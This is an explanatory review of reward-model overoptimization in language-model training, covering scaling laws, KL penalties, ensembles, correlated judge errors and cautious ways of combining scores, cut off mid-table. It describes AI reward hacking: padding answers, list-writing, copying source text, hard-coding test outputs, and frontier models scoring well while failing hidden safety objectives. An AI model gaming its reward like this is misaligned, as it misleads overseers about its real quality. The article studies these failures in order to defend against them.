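# Making proxies robust to optimization: ensembles, pessimism, hidden metrics and revision

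## How a proxy fails under optimization, and how the failure is measured

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard or impossible to measure directly. Colleges select applicants by school grades because they cannot see how the applicants will do later. Universities count citations in place of scientific contribution. AI companies train chatbots to raise a score computed by a model of human preferences, since asking a person about every answer would be slow and expensive. These proxies work because they normally rise and fall with the goal, but they tend to stop doing so once people or machines work hard to raise them. The social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart described this problem independently, and most writers now call it Goodhart's law.

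A designer can limit how hard the proxy is optimized, for instance by stopping early. She can also make the measurement more robust to optimization by combining several proxies, scoring cautiously where the proxy's estimates are uncertain, hiding or randomizing part of what counts, or replacing the measure when it no longer tracks the goal.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. The *true objective* is what the teacher wants, which is learning. The *proxy* is the number of questions. The *optimizer* is whatever selects or changes behaviour to raise the proxy, in this case the students. At first the announcement may draw good questions out of quiet students, and learning rises with the count. Later, students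 ask questions that waste the lesson, and learning falls while the count keeps rising. *Divergence* is the point at which, and the degree to which, further gains on the proxy stop bringing gains on the true objective. *Gaming* is raising the score by means that do not serve the true objective, such as asking questions for the sake of asking.

### The same failure in a language model

In language-model training, the proxy is a learned score. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a *reward model* on those comparisons to give the higher score to the answer a person would probably choose. Developers then optimize the model that writes the answers, called the *policy*, against that score. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the comparisons, the reward model will treat length as a sign of quality, and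 past some point the policy can raise its score by padding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as its example and reports that, in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. Gaming by an AI system is called *reward hacking*, and optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective begins to fall is called *overoptimization*.

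*Best-of-n sampling* is one of two common ways to optimize against a reward model. It leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n means more optimization pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring of a thousand answers is likely to be one the reward model overrates.

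*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. After each batch of answers, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because each update builds on the last, the policy can end up far from where it began.

Researchers measure that distance with the *KL divergence*. For each answer from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over all the optimized policy's answers, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A policy that keeps only the best-scoring one in 55 of its original answers has moved about 4 nats, because the natural logarithm of 55 is about 4. For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives zero at n = 1 and about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

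A *KL penalty* subtracts a constant times that same log ratio from the reward for each answer. An answer that the starting policy would rarely give therefore needs a much higher score to become likely under the trained policy.

### Changing the measure and restraining the optimizer

Manheim starts from the properties that a designer would like a metric to have but can rarely get all at once. The metric should cost little, and it should be immediate, so that people get feedback while they can still act on it. It should be simple, because people cannot aim at a measure they do not understand. It should be fair, which means, among other things, that it is in proportion to the goal and does not favour some groups over others. Finally, it should resist corruption, both by the people it measures and by the administrators who run it. Each of the strategies he lists makes a metric harder to game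 but worse in some other way.

The most familiar of them is to use several proxies, which he calls diversification. A school that measures only reading and arithmetic gives science, art and sport zero weight. Even a crude measure of time spent in art classes reduces the pressure to cancel them. But each added measure makes the system harder to follow, and the designer has to work out how people might game that measure too. Adding measures also doesn't help if they all share a weakness. For example, testing more subjects doesn't help when students cheat on tests.

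Secrecy works because people cannot aim at a number they do not know about. They still need to understand the goal, or the hidden metric gives them no reason to do anything in particular. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), the peer-reviewed revision of the paper, keeps secrecy on the list but warns that it degrades as people collect rewards and infer the rule. Manheim recommends secrecy mostly for measures that an institution uses once and then changes, as examiners do with exam questions. Secrecy can also fail when managers' own standing depends on the results, because they have a motive to help people cheat.

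Randomization, such as choosing the weights of several measures at random, lowers the average gain from any one way of gaming them. But random weights match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and people may well find them unfair. Evaluators can also set the weights after the work is done, but this delays feedback and gives them discretion that they can abuse. The last step of the design process Manheim recommends is to plan routine reviews of the metrics, because behaviour drifts even when a measure works well at first.

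Pessimism, which is not on his list, comes from statistics and machine learning. It means scoring an option by a low estimate of its value, lower where the proxy is less certain. A designer can approximate this by training several reward models and taking the lowest of their scores. Pessimism probably suits machines better than institutions. A school would struggle to explain to a pupil that she got a lower mark because her examiners disagreed about her, and the marking would be less fair, which is one of the properties above.

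Unlike the other entries on the list, the one Manheim calls limiting maximization leaves the measurement unchanged. For example, salespeople who earn a fixed bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues than salespeople whose pay rises with every extra sale. But the limit can itself become the target. Manheim gives a case from the safety writer Steven Shorrock in which regulators capped the duty hours of flight crews, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could.

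The KL penalty and early stopping are also restraints of this kind. They limit how far the optimizer can push a given proxy, whereas a better proxy could be pushed further before harm sets in. Gao and colleagues found the two nearly interchangeable in their reinforcement-learning runs. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

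A KL penalty, which limits how far a policy moves from its starting model, can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed error, where very large mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed error, where they are less rare. Loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value if the error is light-tailed, but if it is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward and do no better on the true objective than the starting model. This can happen because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity under the starting model. A policy can therefore give a wildly overrated answer very occasionally, add almost nothing to the KL divergence, and raise its average score without limit while its typical answer stays the same. The reward models they examined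 looked light-tailed, but they expect that later sources of reward may not be, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

### Putting numbers on the failure

Measuring overoptimization requires the true objective, which nobody can measure directly at scale. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold reward model*, and treated its score as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and the gold score's variance to one, so a gold score of 1 means one standard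 deviation above the starting policy's average.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, flattened and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves describe the gold score R:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(a − b d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimization initially produces gains, and b determines how quickly further optimization becomes harmful. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the user is no better off than with the starting policy. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

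Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with two ways a proxy can fail. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average V/(V + W) points of true reward, where V is the variance of the true reward and W that of the noise. If the variances are equal, true reward rises by half as much as the proxy score. This noise makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain but never reverses it, so they attribute the a term to it.

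A reversal needs another cause, which they expect to be mainly answers *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, length might track quality across all the training examples but stop doing so for answers three times as long as any of them. They interpret the b term as reflecting this failure, and it shrank smoothly as the proxy models got larger. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

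The best evidence for the parabola is that it predicted new data. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where the formula still held. A similar curve has since appeared in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses the reinforcement-learning formula to relate these methods' KL divergence to their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

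The smooth overoptimization curve describes averages, and single questions do not follow it, as Gao and colleagues note. Their paper includes the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a small proxy model to score them. At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, and the proxy score had risen to 0.90 while the gold score had fallen to −0.34, as the curve would predict. But at n = 30,000 the top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A person would surely have chosen the sponge, so the gold reward model is also a proxy, and this kind of experiment cannot measure how it differs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues name that gap as the main limitation of their work.

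KL divergence is an imperfect scale for optimization. Reinforcement learning reaches the same proxy score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same KL value means different things under the two methods, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare them. KL can also mislead within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tests a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting model. Policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from the starting model without immediate collapse, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy at similar KL values was severely overoptimized.

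The formulas were also fitted to data rather than derived. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but Gao and colleagues kept it because a better-behaved alternative extrapolated worse. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, the only one of the two scores that a developer sees in ordinary training.

A last reservation is that the policies were tiny by present standards. Gao and colleagues considered them too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and cautioned that the curves might break down for stronger ones. Later evidence supports that caution. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models in small simulated environments earned high visible reward while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives, with no training on the task, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. The result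 does not show that a model set out to deceive its scorer, but it does suggest that a curve from 2022 is a poor guide to how abruptly the proxy and the true objective can diverge under a capable optimizer.

### Moving the peak and removing it

Even so, the parabola is useful for estimating how much further a remedy lets optimization go before the peak. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with n near 150. If a remedy, such as a better combination of proxies, halves b and leaves a unchanged, the peak moves to d = 4, or 16 nats, which corresponds to n near 24 million.

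| n | KL (nats) | d | True reward, b = 0.25 | True reward, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 | 0.80 | 1.85 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The remedy doubles the best attainable reward. At 24 million samples, the proxy with the remedy reaches its maximum reward, while the proxy without it gives no gain. But an experimenter who compared the two only up to n = 60,000 would see one curve rise and fall and the other only rise, and might well report that the remedy had eliminated overoptimization. The second curve also falls beyond 16 nats, and it reaches zero at 64. Under this formula, the peak disappears only if b = 0.

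Real experiments stop in this range. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found no overoptimization in best-of-n with cautious scoring, but its tests stopped at n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, where the computing budget ran out. The result is equally compatible with cautious scoring eliminating overoptimization and with a peak a few nats further on.

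Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n, with some conditions on the distributions, expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A curve that has risen and then started to fall will therefore keep falling. A curve that is still rising at the last point measured may keep rising or may later fall, and the theorem does not settle which. They also offer an algorithm that finds the best n, but it needs true rewards as well as proxy rewards, and the designer has few true rewards.

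The figure of 24 million relies on the usual expression for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is only an upper bound on the true value, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). If the starting policy gives an answer one time in a thousand, selecting that answer can move the policy at most about 7 nats, the natural logarithm of a thousand, however many samples one draws. For prompts with a few likely answers, 16 nats may therefore be out of reach, and a designer who only samples would never get to a peak at that distance. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and its KL increases much faster. Its curve is also more sensitive to b. With a/b = 4, halving b multiplies the d at which the peak occurs by about 55.

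*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far data alone could move the peak. It models optimization as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, with M noisy or noiseless comparisons as the only information. The gain in true reward then grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget, K, until K reaches about the logarithm of M, where the gain levels off. In this model, the ceiling applies to any way of using the comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

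Ten times as many comparisons thus extend the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. Going from 4 nats to 16 on data alone, as in the example above, would take roughly 160,000 times as many. The real requirement may be lower, because this estimate assumes independence, while a real reward model learns something about similar answers from each one it sees. The good fit in the experiments also covers at most 300,000 comparisons. Still, the logarithm explains why a partial remedy can look complete. Each further nat of safe optimization multiplies the number of comparisons needed, and the number of samples needed for best-of-n experiments grows at a similar rate, so testing tends to end before it reaches the peak.

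## Choosing proxies whose errors differ

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several proxies for the same objective. When one proxy overrates an answer, the others may not, so the average may be closer to the truth. This works less well when the proxies make similar errors.

### What correlation costs

Suppose a designer has k proxies. Each equals the true value plus an error, every error has variance s, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is k variances of s plus k(k − 1) covariances of rs. Averaging divides the sum by k, and so its variance by k², which leaves

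s(r + (1 − r)/k).

Adding proxies shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the error variance never falls below rs.

For example, suppose the true value and each proxy's error are normally distributed with variance 1, and the designer keeps the best-scoring of 1,000 options. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect proxy would find an option worth 3.24 on average. If the averaged error has variance W, the winning score is on average 3.24 × √(1 + W). On average, a share 1/(1 + W) of that score is true value, so the expected true value is 3.24/√(1 + W).

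| Proxies | W | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.84 | 2.39 |
| Any number, errors correlated at 0.8 | at least 0.80 | at most 2.42 |
| Two, independent errors | 0.50 | 2.65 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.20 | 2.96 |

Five proxies with independent errors recover about 70% of what a single proxy loses to error, while five with highly correlated errors recover about 10%. Two proxies with independent errors do better than any number of proxies whose errors are correlated at 0.8.

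Selection also acts mostly on the error that the proxies share. If the correlation of 0.8 comes from one common error, the five proxies overrate the winning option by about 2.0 points on average, and the common error accounts for 1.9. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly breaks down a language model grader's score into the true reward, a bias and noise, and describes reward hacking as optimization pressure building up on the bias.

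The example contains only noise, but a fall in true reward probably comes mainly from out-of-distribution answers. The correlation r therefore matters most on answers that an optimizer has pushed far from the training data, where it may be quite different from the r measured on ordinary answers.

### Ensembles that differ only by a random seed

A reward model usually starts as a language model *pretrained* on a large body of general text. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of human comparisons. They can build an ensemble with the least compute by repeating only the fine-tuning, with a different random seed each time.

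Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this and got a negative result. They made copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. If the copies erred differently, they would disagree most where they were likely to be wrong, and a developer could send those cases to human labellers first. But a reward model trained on 4,096 comparisons chosen this way was no better than one trained on random comparisons.

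To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct prediction for every pair. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their error was 0.25 with three copies and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variance in error. They suspected this was because all the copies started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps a model close to its pretrained version, but this also keeps the copies close to one another. They suggested pretraining several models separately.

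In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained the company's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that stay consistent with the article.

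The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary data. The 3-billion-parameter models predicted the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across the 25. Their scores diverged under optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the same summary 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it 2.35. When choosing among 16 summaries, two models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. The models' rankings of the policy's answers also agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

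Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models, which had either different pretraining seeds or the same pretraining seed and different fine-tuning seeds. In the main test, they used the ensemble's average score to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and a larger T5 reward model compared the pick with the starting policy's summary. The pick won 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Compared with the single model's pick, it lost about a third less often with different pretraining seeds and about a seventh less often with different fine-tuning seeds. For dialogue, with the best of 32, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, in the same order.

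Reinforcement learning optimizes the proxy more strongly than sampling 64 answers does, and the differences were larger with it. The table shows the dialogue policy's reward, as scored by the larger T5 model, after training against reward models with 220 million parameters. The ensembles again used the average score.

| KL penalty constant | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
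|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

All three columns eventually fall as the penalty weakens. Different pretraining seeds let the designer weaken the penalty further before this happens, but they don't prevent it. With members of 3 billion parameters, the pretraining ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty tested, so where it peaks is unknown.

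An evaluator has to differ from the ensemble for the same reason that the members have to differ from each other. The larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share their errors and overstate their success. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen those comparisons. The ensembles still did better than single reward models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than T5 did, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

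### Why the members extrapolate alike

Eisenstein and colleagues also went looking for particular hacks that the ensembles had failed to stop, and found five, in ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. The same happened to policies trained against three of the five members separately.
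- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for consistency became much shorter.
- The same news summaries dropped most of their specifics, such as numbers.

Ensembles in general helped little on the news task. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries, which contain little that could be wrong.

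The ensemble members agree about these hacks because they were trained on the same comparisons, which constrain them only within the range of the data. In the Reddit data, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so every reward model could learn to score longer summaries higher.

Suppose five models add between 0.9 and 1.1 points for every ten words beyond the usual length, though real readers would see no gain. For a summary 100 words too long, each model gives 9 to 11 undeserved points, so their errors differ by at most 2 points. Averaging the scores still leaves an error of at least 9 points, and so does taking the lowest score, as more cautious rules for combining scores do.

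Earlier work on image classifiers and other networks had found the same weakness in ensembles, which estimate uncertainty well near the *decision boundary*, where two options are almost equally good, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves a policy away from the boundary and into the region where the members confidently make the same mistake. Disagreement between members is therefore a poor warning sign, because it reveals errors that averaging would have reduced anyway and misses the shared ones.

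The list habit is harder to explain, because lists were about as common in the rejected answers as in the preferred ones. It may come from something that often accompanies lists, or from pretraining, but the experiment does not show which.

### Sources of difference

Since different seeds are not enough, a designer needs larger differences between proxies. Creating them during pretraining is the most expensive option, and developers have mostly made ensembles cheaper instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which one shared network feeds several output layers, and others in which each member adds its own small set of trained parameters to a common model (LoRA). The LoRA version resisted reward hacking better in one comparison. The members share a pretrained model in both designs, so they inherit its errors.

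*Training data* is easier to vary, but random subsets of one dataset differ very little. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, giving each copy its own random half of the data made no significant difference to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, which revealed some overoptimization. The gap probably understated the full amount, because both models had the same pretraining data.

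Splitting the data also leaves the labellers' habits in both halves. Gleave and Irving describe an early project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed labellers who, under time pressure, had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. An ensemble of any size trained on those labels would have learned to reward copying. Getting different errors would have required different labellers, or at least different instructions and more time per comparison.

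*Model family*, meaning which company's pretrained model the proxy is built on, makes a more visible difference. Christian (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open-weight reward models on word lists that psychologists use to study values. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency", roughly words about competence and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion", words about warmth and fellowship. The difference persisted when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and Christian traced it to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to words. An ensemble that mixes Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models could therefore cancel some of this bias, whereas an ensemble of five Llama-based models would keep it even if each was trained on different data.

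### How alike model judges are

Instead of training a reward model, developers now often ask a general language model, called a *judge*, to grade answers from written instructions. Most recent evidence suggests that the errors of judges from different companies differ less than developers might hope, though combining such judges looks like an easy way to get varied proxies.

Models tend to make the same mistakes even when they only answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a company or an architecture raised agreement by 7 or 8 points on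 the second leaderboard. But in the paper's regression, a typical pair that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so a shared company or architecture doesn't explain most of the agreement above chance.

More accurate models also had more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. Across 130 models, each compared with models of similar ability from other developers, mistakes overlapped more as ability rose. Better judges may therefore improve an ensemble less than one would hope. Each proxy's error variance s shrinks as models improve, but r grows, and an optimizer can exploit the shared error that r measures.

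Two studies from 2026 express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. This number is s divided by the variance of the averaged error, or k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

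The panel got 72.0% of the questions right. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates got about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

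The difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the shortfall on the main dataset. The human annotators disagreed about many questions, and a judge that departs from a narrow human majority has not made much of a mistake, so Kohli simulated easy and hard questions separately to account for this. A test on pairs of chatbot answers, where the panel did much better, also gave a value of about 2.

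Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference judgements, which are closer to what a reward model does. Their ten judges, five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For two judges that differed only in training seed, the error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini models were about as correlated with one another.

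Judges also tend to overrate answers from models like themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model right on 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a preference linked to model family in all four of the families it tested. If a designer trains a policy with a judge from the same family, the judge probably overrates the policy from the start.

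Panels compare better with an arbitrary single judge than with the best one. Kohli's panel only matched or lost to the best judge, but the best judge varied by dataset, and a designer without correct answers would not know which to pick. Earlier work that favoured panels compared them with the average judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also cites evidence that consensus across models beats sampling one model repeatedly. But a panel's knowledge can be hard to extract. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

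### Mixing kinds of grader

Graders' errors differ more when the graders work in different ways. Hossain and colleagues found a mild version of this effect by mixing strong and weak models. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

Accuracy also matters, not just independence. The small judges were right only about 66% of the time on the same pairs. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5%, better than the six frontier judges (90.0%) but worse than the three from different companies (93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, where the frontier judges were hardly better than the small ones, the mixed panel did best. As a rough rule, if a weaker proxy's errors are independent of the first proxy's, an equal average of the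 two improves on the first alone only when the weaker proxy's error variance is less than three times the first's.

Errors differ most between different *kinds of measure*. For a coding assistant, a learned score may overrate a confident, well-formatted explanation. An executable test ignores the explanation but passes a program that simply returns the expected answers for the tested inputs. A written rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one, can penalize that trick if its author thought of it. A human reviewer can notice tricks nobody anticipated, but is slow and takes shortcuts when hurried, as the labellers who rewarded copying did. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years. Executable tests take few resources to run, but they exist mainly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where someone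 can specify a correct result in advance.

The designer wants a set of measures that no single trick can raise together. For example, a padded explanation raises only the learned score, and a hard-coded answer raises only the test result.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that changing the kind of measure matters more than changing the model that applies it. The researchers, at the data-labelling company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question. GPT-4o-mini checked the rubric criteria in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in others. Three frontier models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then checked the same criteria.

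With the weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak checker made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but when the researchers sorted all 53,447, they found that both checkers had made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For instance, both gave credit when an answer met one half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. An ensemble of the two would therefore mostly have combined the same errors. The frontier panel may well share some of these errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a stronger reference, not the truth.

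They then used strong judges to compare the trained model with the model it had started from. Judges that followed the rubric preferred the trained model, and judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A better judge using the same rubrics could not have caught this, because the fault lay in what the rubrics left out. Judging overall quality without a rubric did catch it, but such judgments have the vagueness that rubrics are meant to avoid.

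Designers can estimate how alike their graders are before relying on them. Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small trusted set of examples and recording which graders err on which. The set should include answers from an optimized policy, because Eisenstein's reward models looked alike until optimization began. Hossain and colleagues also found that when a few graders share a blind spot that the rest do not have, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote gets less reliable. The average correlation is therefore not enough, and only the record of which graders erred on which examples reveals such a group.

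## Combining the scores cautiously

A designer with several proxies needs a rule for combining their scores into one number, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both optimize a single score. The obvious rule is to average the scores. Cautious rules give a number below the average when the scores disagree, because disagreement means at least one proxy is wrong about the answer.

### The rules

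Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores x₁ to x_k. The designer can score the answer by:

- the *mean*, m = (x₁ + … + x_k)/k
- the *median*, which is the middle score once she has put them in order
- the *minimum*, min(x₁, …, x_k), also called worst-case optimization
- the mean minus a *variance penalty*, m − λv, where v is the average squared distance of the scores from m, and λ is a weight that she chooses
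- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, m − λ√v

Averaging the scores is not a cautious rule. If one model greatly overrates an answer, the mean rises too, so an optimizer can exploit that model.

### A common zero

Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because training fits only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If one answer scores d points more than the other, the model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these predictions, so the overall level of a model's scores for a prompt is arbitrary. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this level can also differ from prompt to prompt.

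For example, suppose one model scores answers P and Q at 1 and 2, and a second model scores them at 2 and 1. The two answers tie under every rule. Adding ten points to all of the second model's scores makes them 12 and 11. The mean still ties, at 6.5 each, but the minimum is now 1 for P and 2 for Q, so it depends only on the first model. The variance penalty also favours Q, because its two scores are 9 points apart and P's are 11 apart. With three models whose scores were at very different levels, the median would always be the middle model's score.

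The remedy is to subtract from each model's score its score for a reference answer to the same prompt. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on that prompt, estimated from 64 sampled answers.

Scores also need a common scale, or a model whose scores vary widely will dominate the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each model's average and divide by its spread, estimating both on data reserved for this purpose. They warn that subtracting a model's average across all prompts does not remove differences in score level between models that change from prompt to prompt.

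### Three answers under each rule

Suppose five reward models use the same zero point and scale, and each scores the same three answers to a prompt. The penalties in the last two columns have a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance penalty | Standard deviation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.04 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.03 | 1.99 |
| B | 6.0, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
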